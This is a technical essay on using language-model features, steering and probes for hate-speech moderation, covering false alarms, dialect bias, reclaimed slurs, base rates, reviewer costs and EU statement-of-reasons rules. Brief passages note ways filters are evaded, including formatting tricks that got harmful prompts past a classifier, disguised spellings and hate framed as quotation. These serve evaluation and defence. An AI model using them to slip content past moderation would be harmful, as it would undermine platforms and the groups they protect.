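Goyal and colleagues checked what a steered model still knows about offensive language. They asked the instruction-trained Gemma 2 2B about the history of a swear word, why a list of vulgar words and slurs is harmful, and why racial slurs are harmful. They compared its normal answers with 12 answers given under per-token steering, using two layers and two strengths for each question. The steered model still explained that slurs are harmful because of their history of racism and dehumanisation. It garbled some of the offensive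 words, and in one answer it reduced a swear word to its first letter.

Goyal and colleagues consider this the ideal outcome, and for a chatbot it may be. The answers suggest that steering doesn't erase everything the model knows about slurs. But the question "Why are racial slurs harmful?" already states that the language is harmful, which a moderator would have to decide. The model could give a good general answer and still misjudge a particular comment. The test also included no politely worded hate, and no harmless comments that could reveal false alarms. The garbling could be a problem for moderation if the model has to quote the words that led to its decision.

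A proper test would use comments that people have already labelled, perhaps 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless. The hateful ones should include both slurs and polite hostility, and the harmless ones should include friendly swearing and people quoting slurs to object to them. The engineer would ask the same model to judge every comment three times: without steering, with the hate direction subtracted at the chatbot's usual strength, and with a random direction subtracted at the same strength. With 1,000 hateful comments, a recall of about 80% has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of five points would be easy to see.

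A researcher testing this should record the probability of the answer "hateful" as well as the verdict, because subtracting the hate direction may lower that probability for every comment. Recall would then fall, but if the comments stay in the same order, a lower threshold restores it. If AUC falls more than it does when a random direction is subtracted, the model has become worse at telling hateful comments from harmless ones.

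### Separate settings for writing and judging

Until someone runs this test, the safer choice is to turn steering off when the model judges comments. This is easy with methods that edit the hidden state, because the operator can apply the edit for the chatbot and skip it for the filter without loading a second model. Methods that permanently change the weights require a second copy of the weights they change. EigenShift changes only the final layer. In a typical Llama model with 32,000 vocabulary entries and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, that layer has about 131 million weights, or about 2% of a 7-billion-weight model.

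The engineer can still save work by using the same labelled texts for both jobs. She could subtract one average from the other to get a direction for steering and train a probe to get one for detection, then test each on its own job. She should also set separate thresholds. A false alarm in the chatbot may cause only a slight edit to one token, so steering can start at a lower score than the one at which the forum removes a comment. If the forum later switches models, she should repeat both tests, because Sadeghi and Becker found that directions for detection and directions for steering transfer differently between models.

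To evaluate the chatbot, she needs a scorer that doesn't use the hate feature and didn't supply its training labels. If SCAR's unit learned from Perspective scores, for example, another classifier should score the replies. That classifier may still share some of Perspective's mistakes, so people should also read a sample of the replies, including some with low scores from both tools.

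## Which speech these filters misjudge

A hate feature often responds to swearing, slurs and the names of minority groups, which also appear in plenty of harmless speech. It therefore wrongly flags some comments and misses hate that contains none of these words. Both errors can hurt the same people. For example, a filter might delete a gay man's joke with his friends but leave up a polite post arguing that gay people should not teach.

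### Harmless speech that resembles hate

The table shows how a comment filter, or a chatbot that subtracts the feature while it writes, could mishandle six kinds of harmless speech. These predictions are based on how the methods work, not on measurements.

| Harmless speech | Feature likely to fire | Comment filter | Steered reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly swearing: "Holy shit, what a goal!" | Profanity | Flags the fan | Writes unconvincing dialogue for a football fan |
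| A reclaimed slur in a greeting between friends | Slurs | Removes the greeting | Garbles the name of a festival that uses the word |
| A post in African American English | Informal or aggressive tone | Scores it higher than the same post in standard English | Avoids the user's dialect |
| A victim's account: "He said my people are vermin" | Dehumanising insults | Removes the victim's post | Drafts a complaint that leaves out the insult |
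| Counter-speech: "Stop calling [group] vermin" | Dehumanising insults | Removes the objection along with the hate | Objects only vaguely, or refuses to answer |
| History: "The posters called [group] vermin" | Dehumanising insults | Removes the history post | Summarises the posters without their wording |

The chatbot's errors would be harder to notice. A forum member can see that a comment has disappeared and complain, but a student who gets a vague summary of a propaganda poster may not realise that steering made it vague.

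### Swearing without hate

Ye, Song and colleagues tested how much hate detectors rely on swearing in *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026). They sorted English sentences from HateCheck, a set of short test sentences for hate detectors, by whether they were hateful and whether they contained profanity. For example, "The fucking train is late again" is profane but harmless, and "Adam and Eve, not Adam and Steve" is hateful but contains no profanity. They tested Perspective API, four general language models and Llama Guard 3. The language models were consistently weak on harmless sentences with profanity and hateful sentences without it.

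The team then changed only the profanity. When they masked the swear word in harmless sentences, accuracy rose sharply, often to nearly 100%, so the swear word had caused most of the false alarms. When they added a swear word to the end of clean, harmless sentences, accuracy fell considerably, and it fell more for larger models than for smaller ones. Llama Guard 3 was the most robust, which suggests that training for moderation helps.

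Masking swear words also made every system worse at recognising hateful sentences that contained them, but this is weaker evidence because, as Ye and colleagues point out, some of those sentences are no longer clearly hateful without the swear word. Adding a swear word has a similar problem, since it can make a neutral sentence about refugees sound hostile. The study has not been peer reviewed.

An engineer could use the same method on a concept feature, though Ye and colleagues did not test any. If masking the swear word in the train sentence lowers the hate reading from 1.9 to 0.2, the feature is mostly responding to profanity. She could then choose a different feature, or retrain her probe with more examples of friendly swearing in the harmless set.

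### Reclaimed slurs

Some members of a group reclaim a slur for that group, using it as a sign of pride or friendship. *Policy Over Purpose* tested whether moderation systems recognise this, using 300 posts, 100 for each of three words: the n-word, an anti-gay slur and a sexist insult. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. By majority vote, they classed about 59% of the posts as reclaimed uses and the rest as derogatory.

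The audit covered four general language models, four moderation systems and Perspective API. It measured their agreement with the community's labels using Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Across all posts, κ ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Agreement was worst for the n-word, where the highest κ was 0.04 and nearly all the others were negative.

A program that labeled every post as reclaimed would be right 59% of the time. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation system did better, and only when the prompt included definitions. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post, so it is a poor choice for this job. Its developers built it mainly to detect harmful requests to chatbots, and this test doesn't show that it fails at that.

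The audit uses "steering" to mean adding definitions to a prompt or policy, not editing hidden states. The researchers steered ShieldGemma, Google's moderation model, by stating in its policy that reclaimed language was not a violation. Its F1 for reclaimed posts rose from 0.45 to 0.64. But the average violation probability it assigned fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses and by 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the falls were almost equal, at 0.15 and 0.13. The new policy therefore worked much like a higher threshold, and would also let more real abuse through.

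Definitions also helped GPT-4o, OpenAI's moderation system and Gemma 2, but made Llama 3 and another general model worse. Part of the improvement may have come from an assumption included in the prompt with definitions, that the author belonged to the group. The annotators had to assume this too, but the shorter prompt left it out, which made the question harder for the models.

A feature-based filter has the same difficulty, because a comment often doesn't reveal who wrote it. Adding the author's identity to the input might help, but a forum would then have to record its members' ethnicity or sexuality. *Policy Over Purpose* instead recommends human review for language whose meaning depends on the speaker. A forum could use a slur feature to flag these comments for moderators who know the community, instead of removing them automatically. The audit didn't test this arrangement.

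### Kind words about minority groups

Naming a group can raise a comment's toxicity score even when the comment is kind. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) found this in a classifier from the makers of Detoxify, in *Towards Procedural Fairness*. They used concept activation vectors, as the study of anti-Asian abuse did, to measure how often a small step towards a concept would raise the classifier's score.

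The first test used sentences of the form "They are terrible", with 100 adjectives at each of five levels from very negative to very positive. The toxicity score had a sensitivity of 0.87 to very negative sentences, 0.47 to negative ones and zero to the other three levels. This is reasonable, since insults usually contain negative words.

The pattern changed when the team replaced "They" with the name of a group. For most groups, even neutral adjectives now raised the toxicity score. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, very positive adjectives still raised it strongly, so adding "Black people are wonderful" to a conversation would tend to make it look more toxic. The classifier's score for sexually explicit content also rose when a sentence mentioned gay people, whatever the adjective. For disabled people, even very negative adjectives did not reliably raise the toxicity score, so the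 classifier might miss abuse against them.

The classifier still made these errors even though its developers had trained it to reduce bias in sentences that mention such groups. However, some of the increases may be too small to change how the classifier labels a sentence, and Nejadgholi and colleagues used only one sentence pattern.

One remedy, suggested earlier for decision trees, is to flag a comment only if separate features for the target and for hostility are both strong. In this example, which uses invented readings, one filter flags comments whose two readings add up to at least 2.0, and the other flags only those with at least 1.0 on each feature.

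| Comment | Target | Hostility | Total of at least 2.0 | Both at least 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [Group] are vermin | 2.0 | 3.0 | Flag | Flag |
| [Group] are wonderful | 2.3 | 0.1 | Flag | Pass |
| You're an idiot, go away | 0.1 | 2.2 | Flag | Pass |
| Stop calling [group] vermin | 2.0 | 2.4 | Flag | Flag |

Requiring both features prevents the false alarm on the compliment. It also lets through the personal insult, which may break a forum's rules but isn't hate speech. But it could still flag "I hate Mondays, but my Muslim neighbour brought cake", because the comment expresses hostility and mentions a protected group, even though the hostility isn't aimed at that group. Checking for both features at the same token might help, since attention can carry information about the target to the hostile word.

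In the closest test of a feature-based filter, Bricken and colleagues used decision trees to detect content about biological weapons, and the trees were less accurate than logistic regression. An engineer would need to test whether the same is true for hateful content.

### Quoting hate to report or oppose it

Separate target and hostility features do not help with "Stop calling [group] vermin", because the sentence contains both. In *Concept-Based Explanations to Test for False Causal Relationships*, Nejadgholi, Kiritchenko and colleagues (2023) tested three abuse classifiers on 140 hateful sentences, such as "[Group] are disgusting", and 140 objections, such as "You have to stop calling [group] disgusting". All three classifiers flagged most of both sets over a large range of thresholds.

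The team averaged each classifier's accuracy over every threshold from 0 to 1. A classifier that scores both sets alike averages 0.50. The classifier trained on TweetEval, a collection of labelled tweets, averaged 0.50, and the other two averaged 0.59 and 0.60.

Averaging accuracy over all thresholds can make a classifier look worse than it is. If every hateful sentence scored 0.95 and every objection scored 0.90, a threshold of 0.92 would separate them perfectly. But accuracy would be 50% at all thresholds outside that gap, and the average would be 52.5%. A forum can set its own threshold, so it should also look at AUC.

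Nejadgholi and colleagues also developed a test that requires no labelled sentences. It measures how much a step towards a concept raises the classifier's score, which the usual sensitivity measure leaves out. For descriptions of protected groups with words of anger or disgust, the average effect was 0.15 for the TweetEval classifier, compared with 0.05 and 0.04 for the other two classifiers. Random concepts had an average effect of 0.01 on the TweetEval classifier. The classifier with the largest effect was also the worst at recognising objections, but three classifiers are too few to show that the test is reliable. An engineer could apply it to a classifier that takes SAE features as input if she can compute the classifier's gradients.

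Asking a language model whether a comment is quoting a slur or using one may not work well either. *Policy Over Purpose* tested whether five systems could choose the context of each slur from eight options, including quotation, recollection and counter-speech. Without definitions, they were right 23% to 35% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. With definitions, four of them improved, the best to 41%, but the fifth fell to 5% because it put almost everything into three categories. People also find the task difficult, and the correct answers came from a majority vote.

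In a feature-based filter, a classifier can give a negative weight to a feature for quoting or objecting, as in the earlier example with Gallifant and colleagues' method. But people could exploit this by presenting their own hate as a quotation, just as formatting requests got harmful prompts past Bricken and colleagues' classifier. The engineer should therefore test the negative weight on both hateful and harmless comments that contain quotations.

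The program running a chatbot could turn steering off while the model copies words from the user's message. If a user asked for help writing a complaint to a landlord, the draft would then include the insult the user wants to report. The steering experiments described earlier did not include this exception.

### Dialect

*Policy Over Purpose* reviews earlier research that found hate classifiers associate African American English with toxicity. A hate feature could have the same flaw if many of the hateful examples were informal tweets and the harmless ones were edited prose.

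*White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* describes a way to look for this kind of bias in hidden states, though it tested simulated decisions about court cases, loans, university admissions and medical questions, not moderation. The researchers computed a gender direction from texts with gender stereotypes, and a race direction mainly from texts in African American English and their standard English versions. For each case, they removed the hidden state's component along the direction, added between −1 and 1 times the direction, and fitted a straight line to the model's answers. If the conviction rate were 40% at −1, 50% at 0 and 60% at 1, the slope would be 10 percentage points per unit.

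On the loan decisions, changing an applicant's stated gender shifted Llama 3.1's predictions by less than one percentage point. Moving the gender direction shifted them by about five points, with men more likely to get a "bad credit" prediction. A test that changes only the words in a prompt may therefore miss some of a model's bias.

In the court cases, the only evidence was something the defendant had said. Moving the race direction towards African American English raised the conviction rate in all four models. The largest effect, 19.7 points, was in a model trained on legal text. With another race direction, from texts in which people wrote as members of different racial groups, the effect was only 4.6 points. The two directions came from different layers and had different scales, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The dialect texts may also have been more informal than the standard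 versions, which would explain part of the effect.

A legal model convicted speakers of African American English 2.9 points more often than speakers of standard English when researchers changed the dialect of the text. But the same model convicted Black defendants 14.7 points less often than white ones when the prompt stated their race. Similarly, a hate filter that treats the words "Black" and "white" equally could still penalise dialect.

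For a linear filter, the effect of dialect on a comment's hate score is simple to calculate. If the hate direction d and the dialect direction r both have length 1, moving the comment's hidden state by λ along r changes its score by λ(d · r). If d · r = 0.3, a move of 2 adds 0.6, which would take a harmless comment from 1.5 to 2.1, above a threshold of 2.0. The engineer could remove this overlap by scoring along d − 0.3r instead, but the filter might then get worse at catching hate written in dialect. She should compare false alarms and recall for each dialect before and after the change.

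### Why lists of slurs lead to missed hate

The features that best detect a set of slurs may be useless for detecting politely worded hate. Suppose a forum has 1,000 hateful training comments, of which 900 contain slurs and 100 politely call for a group's exclusion. An engineer ranks features by how much more often they fire on hateful comments than on harmless ones, as the Qwen team did. The example has three features, each of which fires on 1% of harmless comments.

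| Feature | Comments with slurs | Polite exclusion | All hateful comments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common slurs | 80% | 0% | 72% | 0.71 |
| Rarer slurs | 30% | 0% | 27% | 0.26 |
| Exclusion | 10% | 60% | 15% | 0.14 |

If she keeps the best two features, the filter will flag at least 72% of the hateful comments and none of the polite ones. With 500 comments of each kind of hate, the differences would be 0.39, 0.14 and 0.34, and the exclusion feature would come second, so balancing the sample can change which features she finds.

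Searching with only a list of slurs, as Goyal and colleagues did with their string of profane terms, is an extreme version of this problem. The list contains no polite hate, so an exclusion feature is unlikely to rank near the top. Slightly lowering the filter's threshold or scaling up the slur feature won't fix this, because the slur feature's activation on a polite comment is zero.

### Implicit and coded hate

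Some hateful text is recognizable only to readers who know the background. *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (Gajewska, Budzynska and Chudziak, 2026) gives the example of a text calling for America to return to how things used to be in the South. The text contains no slur and names no group, but a reader who knows about slavery and segregation can see what it implies.

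The system first uses a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge a text. If the model is unsure, it queries a second copy of itself that has background information from Wikipedia about the targeted group. The test used 100 texts from ToxiGen for each of six groups. The table shows the share of hateful texts that each method caught.

| Target | Simple prompt | Step-by-step reasoning | With community background |
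|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 75% | 82% | 80% |
| Asian people | 22% | 54% | 68% |
| Jewish people | 35% | 46% | 75% |
| Muslims | 33% | 56% | 79% |
| Women | 45% | 59% | 71% |
| LGBTQ people | 43% | 59% | 77% |
| Average | 42% | 59% | 75% |

The background information increased recall without causing many more false alarms. On average, 97% of harmless texts still passed, compared with 98% for the simple prompt. The simple prompt's recall averaged 42%, but ranged from 22% for Asian people to 75% for Black people. With so few texts per group, smaller differences may be due to chance.

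Even with the background, the system missed some stereotypes. One text observed that most of the people selling snacks and cleaning up at the cinema were Asian. Another asked why women were still fighting for the vote when they already had it. These could pass as a simple statement and a simple question, but Gajewska and colleagues consider them hateful because the first presents a group as suited to menial work and the second dismisses a group's struggle for equality. Some readers would disagree, so part of the gap in recall may reflect different definitions of hate.

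The closest result for a feature-based filter is from Ermellino and colleagues, whose probes had an F1 of 0.70 to 0.75 on ToxiGen. Gajewska and colleagues' prompted models had an F1 for hateful texts of 0.56 with the simple prompt, 0.72 with step-by-step reasoning and 0.84 with the background. The studies used different samples, and the probes had 500 ToxiGen texts to learn from. Still, a probe can probably do about as well as careful prompting, and background information might help it too. Gajewska and colleagues tested background information only with prompted models, but an engineer could put a short explanation before each comment and retrain the probe on the new hidden states.

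New coded terms are harder to classify, because a model's training data can't include codes that people invented later. Retraining the probe won't help much if the hidden states contain no information about the new meaning. A short, regularly updated glossary in the input could provide that information, but it would also have to explain each term's harmless uses.

Irony is another common cause of errors. *Confident, Calibrated, or Complicit* (Selvaganapathy and Nasim, 2026) found that all the language models tested had trouble with it, including those with more safety training, which were more accurate overall (69.0% compared with 64.1%). The models were also overconfident, so a forum can't rely on a model's confidence to decide which comments a human should review. A probe's score might be a better guide, since Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues found their toxicity probes well calibrated,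 but they did not test irony separately.

### Disguised spelling

Disguising a word changes its tokens, so a feature that responds to the usual spelling may not fire. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* tested toxicity classifiers on a wider range of small changes to wording and spelling. One classifier's accuracy on human-written comments fell from 93% to 79%. Another correctly classified 84.5% of machine-written texts about minority groups before the changes, but almost none afterward. The changes also caused some harmless texts to be flagged as toxic.

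The researchers then switched off one attention head at a time. Some heads mattered for ordinary text. Others mainly contributed to errors on altered text, and switching off one of these raised accuracy on altered comments by 8 to 9 percentage points. The best head to switch off depended partly on which group the text was about, and accuracy improved much more for some groups than for others. These gains may be overstated, because the researchers appear to have chosen the heads using the same altered texts they used to measure the improvement.

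A feature-based filter might handle altered spellings better if it uses activations from a later layer, where the rest of the sentence may have helped the model identify the intended word. The experiment didn't test this, because it used BERT and RoBERTa classifiers rather than concept features. An engineer could run her filter on original and altered copies of the same labelled comments and compare recall for each targeted group. If recall is lower on the altered copies, she could correct unusual spellings before the text reaches the model, or add altered comments to the probe's training data. She would also need to check that the correction doesn't change harmless dialect spellings or names into other words.

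### Hate that depends on the conversation

"Send them back where they came from" is harmless under a photo of faulty kettles but hateful under a photo of a refugee family. If the filter receives only the comment, it computes the same hidden states and score in both cases, so no threshold can separate them.

The filter therefore needs the earlier post, or a description of the photo, in its input. It can put this text before the comment and read the features only at the comment's tokens. But attention could then carry information about a post's hostility into the tokens of a reply such as "That's a horrible thing to say", and the filter might flag the reply. The tests of comment filters described earlier used single texts, so they don't show how often this would happen. A suitable test set would include the same comments under different posts, and objections to hateful posts.

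A toxicity scorer may be given only a chatbot's answer, even though the chatbot itself processes the conversation. If a user asks whether a group should be driven out of town and the chatbot answers "Yes, I agree", a scorer without the question will probably rate the answer harmless, so it needs the question too.

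## What the error rates mean on a platform

Most comments on a platform are harmless, so a filter that rarely makes mistakes can still flag more harmless comments than hateful ones. Suppose a platform receives a million comments a day and 5,000 of them (0.5%) are hateful. On a sensitive setting, its filter flags 80% of the hateful comments (its recall) and 2% of the harmless ones (its false-alarm rate). On a strict setting, the recall is 40% and the false-alarm rate is 0.1%.

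| Setting | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 4,000 | 1,000 | 19,900 | 17% |
| Strict | 2,000 | 3,000 | 995 | 67% |

Moving from the strict setting to the sensitive one catches another 2,000 hateful comments but also flags another 18,905 harmless ones, so fewer than one in ten of the extra flags are correct.

### Why balanced test sets hide this

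The odds that a flagged comment is hateful are the odds before the flag, multiplied by the recall and divided by the false-alarm rate. On the sensitive setting, the multiplier is 0.80 / 0.02 = 40. The platform has one hateful comment for every 199 harmless ones, so a flag raises the odds to 40 to 199, or about 1 to 5. On a balanced test set, the odds start at 1 to 1, so the same filter raises them to 40 to 1, a precision of 98%.

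Choosing a setting by its F1 on a balanced test can lead to the wrong choice for the platform. The sensitive setting has a higher F1 than the strict one on the balanced test (0.88 against 0.57) but a lower F1 on the platform (0.28 against 0.50).

Many test sets are also too small to measure such low false-alarm rates. To reach 90% precision on this platform with 80% recall, a filter could flag at most about one in 2,200 harmless comments. The Qwen team's toxicity test had about 500 harmless texts per language. A filter that good would usually flag none of them, and one with four times the false-alarm rate would flag about one, so it would be hard to tell the two filters apart from their results.

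*To Jev or Not?* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026) compared hate-speech classifiers on four datasets in which 24% to 69% of the texts were hateful. On HateXplain, which contains posts from Twitter and the social network Gab, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna caught 94% of the hateful posts with a precision of 49%. Since 31% of the posts were hateful, Luna must have wrongly flagged about 44% of the others. With the same error rates, its precision on the example platform would be about 1%. Its actual precision there should be higher, because many of HateXplain's non-hateful posts are offensive and therefore harder to classify than ordinary comments.

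### A day of tweets

Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues avoided this problem in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) by testing classifiers on a representative sample. They sampled 540,000 tweets from all public tweets posted during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Twitter changed owners. The sample covered Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish, with extra samples from the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya. Three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful.

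Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. After adjusting for other differences, the team found that scam tweets were 29 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than neutral tweets, but found no clear difference between hateful and neutral tweets.

The team tested Perspective API, GPT-5.1 and up to five popular open classifiers per language. No threshold gave both high precision and high recall in any language. GPT-5.1, which gave only a yes or no, had high recall but very low precision. Perspective's score for attacks on identity did best in all eight languages, but its average precision, a summary of precision across all thresholds, ranged from 0.02 in Turkish to 0.31 in French. A random ordering would have scored about 0.005 in both.

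False alarms came mainly from confusing hate with rudeness. Of the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, 38% on average were offensive but not hateful. Other wrongly flagged tweets quoted hate or depended on context.

The scores were more useful for ranking, with about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2%. If a million comments followed the same pattern, a moderator who read the top 32,000 would find about 1,450 hateful ones, or one in 22. The example filter is optimistic by comparison, because its sensitive setting catches 80% of hateful comments while flagging 2.4% of all comments.

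Tonneau and colleagues did not test concept features. A probe might do better than the classifiers they used, but the probes' good benchmark results mostly come from test sets with a far larger share of hateful text than a real platform has. A probe should therefore also be tested on a random sample of the platform's comments. A sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate a 2% false-alarm rate to within about 0.3 percentage points, but it would contain only about 50 hateful comments, so a measured recall of 80% could easily be wrong by ten percentage points.

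### The price of human review

Tonneau and colleagues also simulated a system in which software ranks tweets and people make the decisions. They assumed that a moderator judges 100 tweets an hour, three moderators judge each tweet, and English-language moderators earn $20 an hour. At those rates, each comment costs $0.60 to review. On the example platform, the sensitive setting would need about 90 moderators working eight-hour shifts, at $14,300 a day, and the strict setting would need about 11, at $1,800 a day. The strict setting finds hateful comments for about $0.90 each, but the extra 2,000 that the sensitive setting finds cost about $6 each.

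The simulation ranked tweets by hate score and by how many likes, replies and shares they received in their first ten minutes. With the number of moderators Twitter reported in 2023, review would have prevented an average of 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets across the six languages with staffing figures. It would have prevented almost none in Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

Preventing 80% of exposure to hateful tweets across all eight languages would require about 21,700 moderators and cost 7.9% of Twitter's 2021 revenue. It would cost 1.3% of revenue for English alone and about $21 million for German. If one moderator judged each tweet, at 200 tweets an hour, the cost for all eight languages would fall to 1.3% of revenue. Finding 80% of the hateful tweets themselves would cost more than preventing 80% of exposure, at 16.6% of revenue, because two thirds of hateful tweets got no reaction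 in the first ten minutes and a system that puts popular tweets first can mostly ignore those.

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that platforms can afford much more review, since the United Kingdom's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global turnover. But a platform that expects to avoid the maximum fine may find it cheaper to leave hateful posts up. The estimated reduction in exposure may also be too high, because the simulation ranks tweets by early engagement and then counts that same engagement as prevented. Moderators could prevent only later engagement, so the estimate holds only as far as early engagement predicts it.

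### Removal, review or a warning

A platform can use a feature score to remove comments automatically, to decide which comments moderators read first, or to warn authors before they post, and which errors are acceptable depends on the use.

Automatic removal needs high precision. If a platform considers one wrongly removed comment as bad as four hateful comments left up, it should remove a comment only when the chance that it is hateful is above 80%. Even at the strict setting, flagged comments have on average a 67% chance of being hateful, so removal would need a higher threshold and would miss more hateful comments than the 3,000 in the table. The remaining mistakes may still mainly affect the groups that hate speech targets.

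False alarms do little harm when comments are ranked for review, because a harmless comment near the top costs $0.60 of reading time and stays up if the moderators judge it correctly. Moderators don't need a threshold, since they can work down the list until their shift ends. A low score on a hateful comment is the serious error, because nobody will read the comment. If the feature responds mainly to slurs, polite calls for exclusion will rank near the bottom every day. Moderators should therefore also read comments that members report and a small random sample of the rest.

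A mistaken warning wastes only a few seconds of the author's time, so warnings seem to be the action for which a platform can accept the most false alarms. If a needless warning is a twentieth as bad as a hateful comment, and every hateful author rewrites the comment after a warning, the platform should warn whenever the chance of hate is above about 5%. Nearly 10% of the extra comments that the sensitive setting flags are hateful, so they meet this condition. But if only one hateful author in ten rewrites the comment, the threshold rises to 33% and the same warnings do more harm than good. Warnings also let people try different spellings until one gets past the filter. A platform could send the 2,995 comments that the strict setting flags to moderators, try warnings on the 20,905 that only the sensitive setting flags, and measure how many authors change their text.

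In a chatbot, a false alarm changes the reply, often without the user noticing. This usually does little harm, because nobody loses a post and the user can ask again, so a higher false-alarm rate is acceptable than for automatic removal of posts. But users will rarely complain about errors they don't notice, so the operator would have to find them by generating replies to the same harmless prompts with and without steering and having people compare them.

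### What a feature trace explains

A trace records which feature caused a flag and at which token. For "[Group] are vermin lol", it might list the feature's number, the token "vermin", a reading of 3.0 and a threshold of 2.0. A moderator can then go straight to the relevant word, and a user who appeals can respond to that specific point, for example by saying "I was quoting the man who insulted me".

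The trace doesn't prove that the comment is hateful. The feature's label is an interpretation and may be wrong. The highlighted word can also mislead, because its hidden state reflects earlier words too. A moderator could test the explanation by replacing "vermin" with "neighbours" and running the comment again. If the reading hardly falls, it was mainly caused by something other than "vermin".

Paschalides and colleagues studied a similar kind of explanation. They asked a model separate questions about a text, such as whether it targeted people for their identity and whether it was abusive, and combined the answers with a fixed rule instead of asking directly whether the text was hateful. This shows which answer decided the verdict, but not whether that answer was right. On three datasets, the method significantly improved classification in 6 of 30 comparisons and worsened it in 11. On a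 fourth, one model's recall fell from 76% to 17%. They conclude that such answers may help reviewers but should not serve as verified reasons for sanctions. The same caution makes sense for feature labels, which nobody has checked against the comment in question.

The six decision models in that study identified which group a text referred to with an F1 above 0.92. None exceeded 0.54 at identifying the type of hateful conduct, such as a threat or dehumanisation, although the two tests used different datasets. If features behave similarly, the part of an explanation that identifies the group would be more reliable than the part that identifies the type of conduct.

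### The statement of reasons in EU law

Article 17 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires hosting services to explain restrictions to the people affected. These restrictions include removing comments, suspending accounts and demoting comments, so a platform that quietly lowers a comment in the feed must explain that too. A warning that the commenter can dismiss probably doesn't need an explanation, because it doesn't restrict anything.

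| What the statement must contain | What a feature trace contributes |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory | Nothing |
| The facts and circumstances behind the decision | The word at which the feature fired |
| Any use of automated means | A record that software detected the comment |
| The law or platform rule, and why the comment breaks it | At most a hint, since a label is not a rule |
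| How to appeal | Nothing |

A usable statement might read: "We removed your comment because it calls members of a religious group 'vermin', which rule 4 forbids. Software found the comment and a moderator decided to remove it. You can appeal for free within six months." Only the word "vermin" came from the trace, and someone had to connect it to the group and to the rule.

The Act asks for statements to be as precise and specific as reasonably possible. Ranucci, Leijten and Graus (2026), in *Towards More Granular Reasoning*, point out that this standard has no benchmark. They cite earlier research finding that over 99.8% of the statements in the EU's public database relied on the platform's own terms rather than a law, and that the explanations were often formulaic. A trace could make the explanations more specific, but a platform could just as easily paste the feature's label into every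 statement, which would leave them formulaic.

*Record Sufficiency* (2026) calls the statement of reasons the most developed existing record of individual decisions with prescribed content. For appeals, a platform would also need to keep details the Act doesn't list, such as the model and SAE versions, the layer and the threshold. Members have at least six months to complain, and if the platform changes models in that time, the old feature number won't identify the same concept in the new model. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, so a platform can't decide an appeal just by running the filter on the comment again. The complaint rules don't apply to most small platforms, although Article 17, which requires the statement of reasons, does.

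Larger services must also publish indicators of their automated tools' accuracy and possible error rate at least once a year. The Act doesn't define these indicators, and the choice of indicator can greatly change how accurate a filter appears. A filter that never flagged anything would classify 99.5% of all comments correctly. The sensitive setting classifies 97.9% correctly, but 83% of the comments it flags are harmless.

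### Computing cost and access

Reading a feature takes little extra compute only if the model is already processing the text. A chatbot's model has to process the conversation anyway, so a probe adds almost no compute and an SAE adds about 3% in the earlier estimate for Qwen3-8B. Forum comments don't normally go through such a model, so the platform has to run every layer up to the one it reads. Running half of Qwen3-8B's layers takes about 4 billion multiplications per token, roughly ten times as many as a classifier with 400 million weights.

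Paschalides and colleagues used short test sentences to measure the speed and cost of classifiers that don't require feature reading. Laya, an open model of about that smaller size, took 48 milliseconds per text on a single graphics card, so it would take about 13 hours to process a million comments one at a time. Classifying a million texts with a hosted service would cost $33 with the decision model Jev, $120 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $1,177 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol. Even GPT-6 Sol would cost less than reviewing the strict setting's 2,995 flagged comments, so for a platform with human moderators, a small gain in precision can be worth more than the savings from a cheaper classifier.

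The platform could also combine models. In an exploratory test, Paschalides and colleagues sent the texts about which Laya was least confident to GPT-6 Sol, and results improved on all three datasets they tried. A large model with a probe could replace Sol, and the platform would then read features only on comments the small model was unsure about. It would still miss any hateful comment that the small model classified as not hateful with high confidence.

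Hosted services like these return only answers, so a customer can't search the model's hidden states for a hate feature. Feature methods require either an open model, such as those in the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, or cooperation from the model's developer. An SAE also has to match the exact model and layer, and training one takes substantial work if no public one exists. But a platform that runs an open model can keep the same filter for as long as it likes, whereas Perspective's users will lose theirs at the end of 2026.
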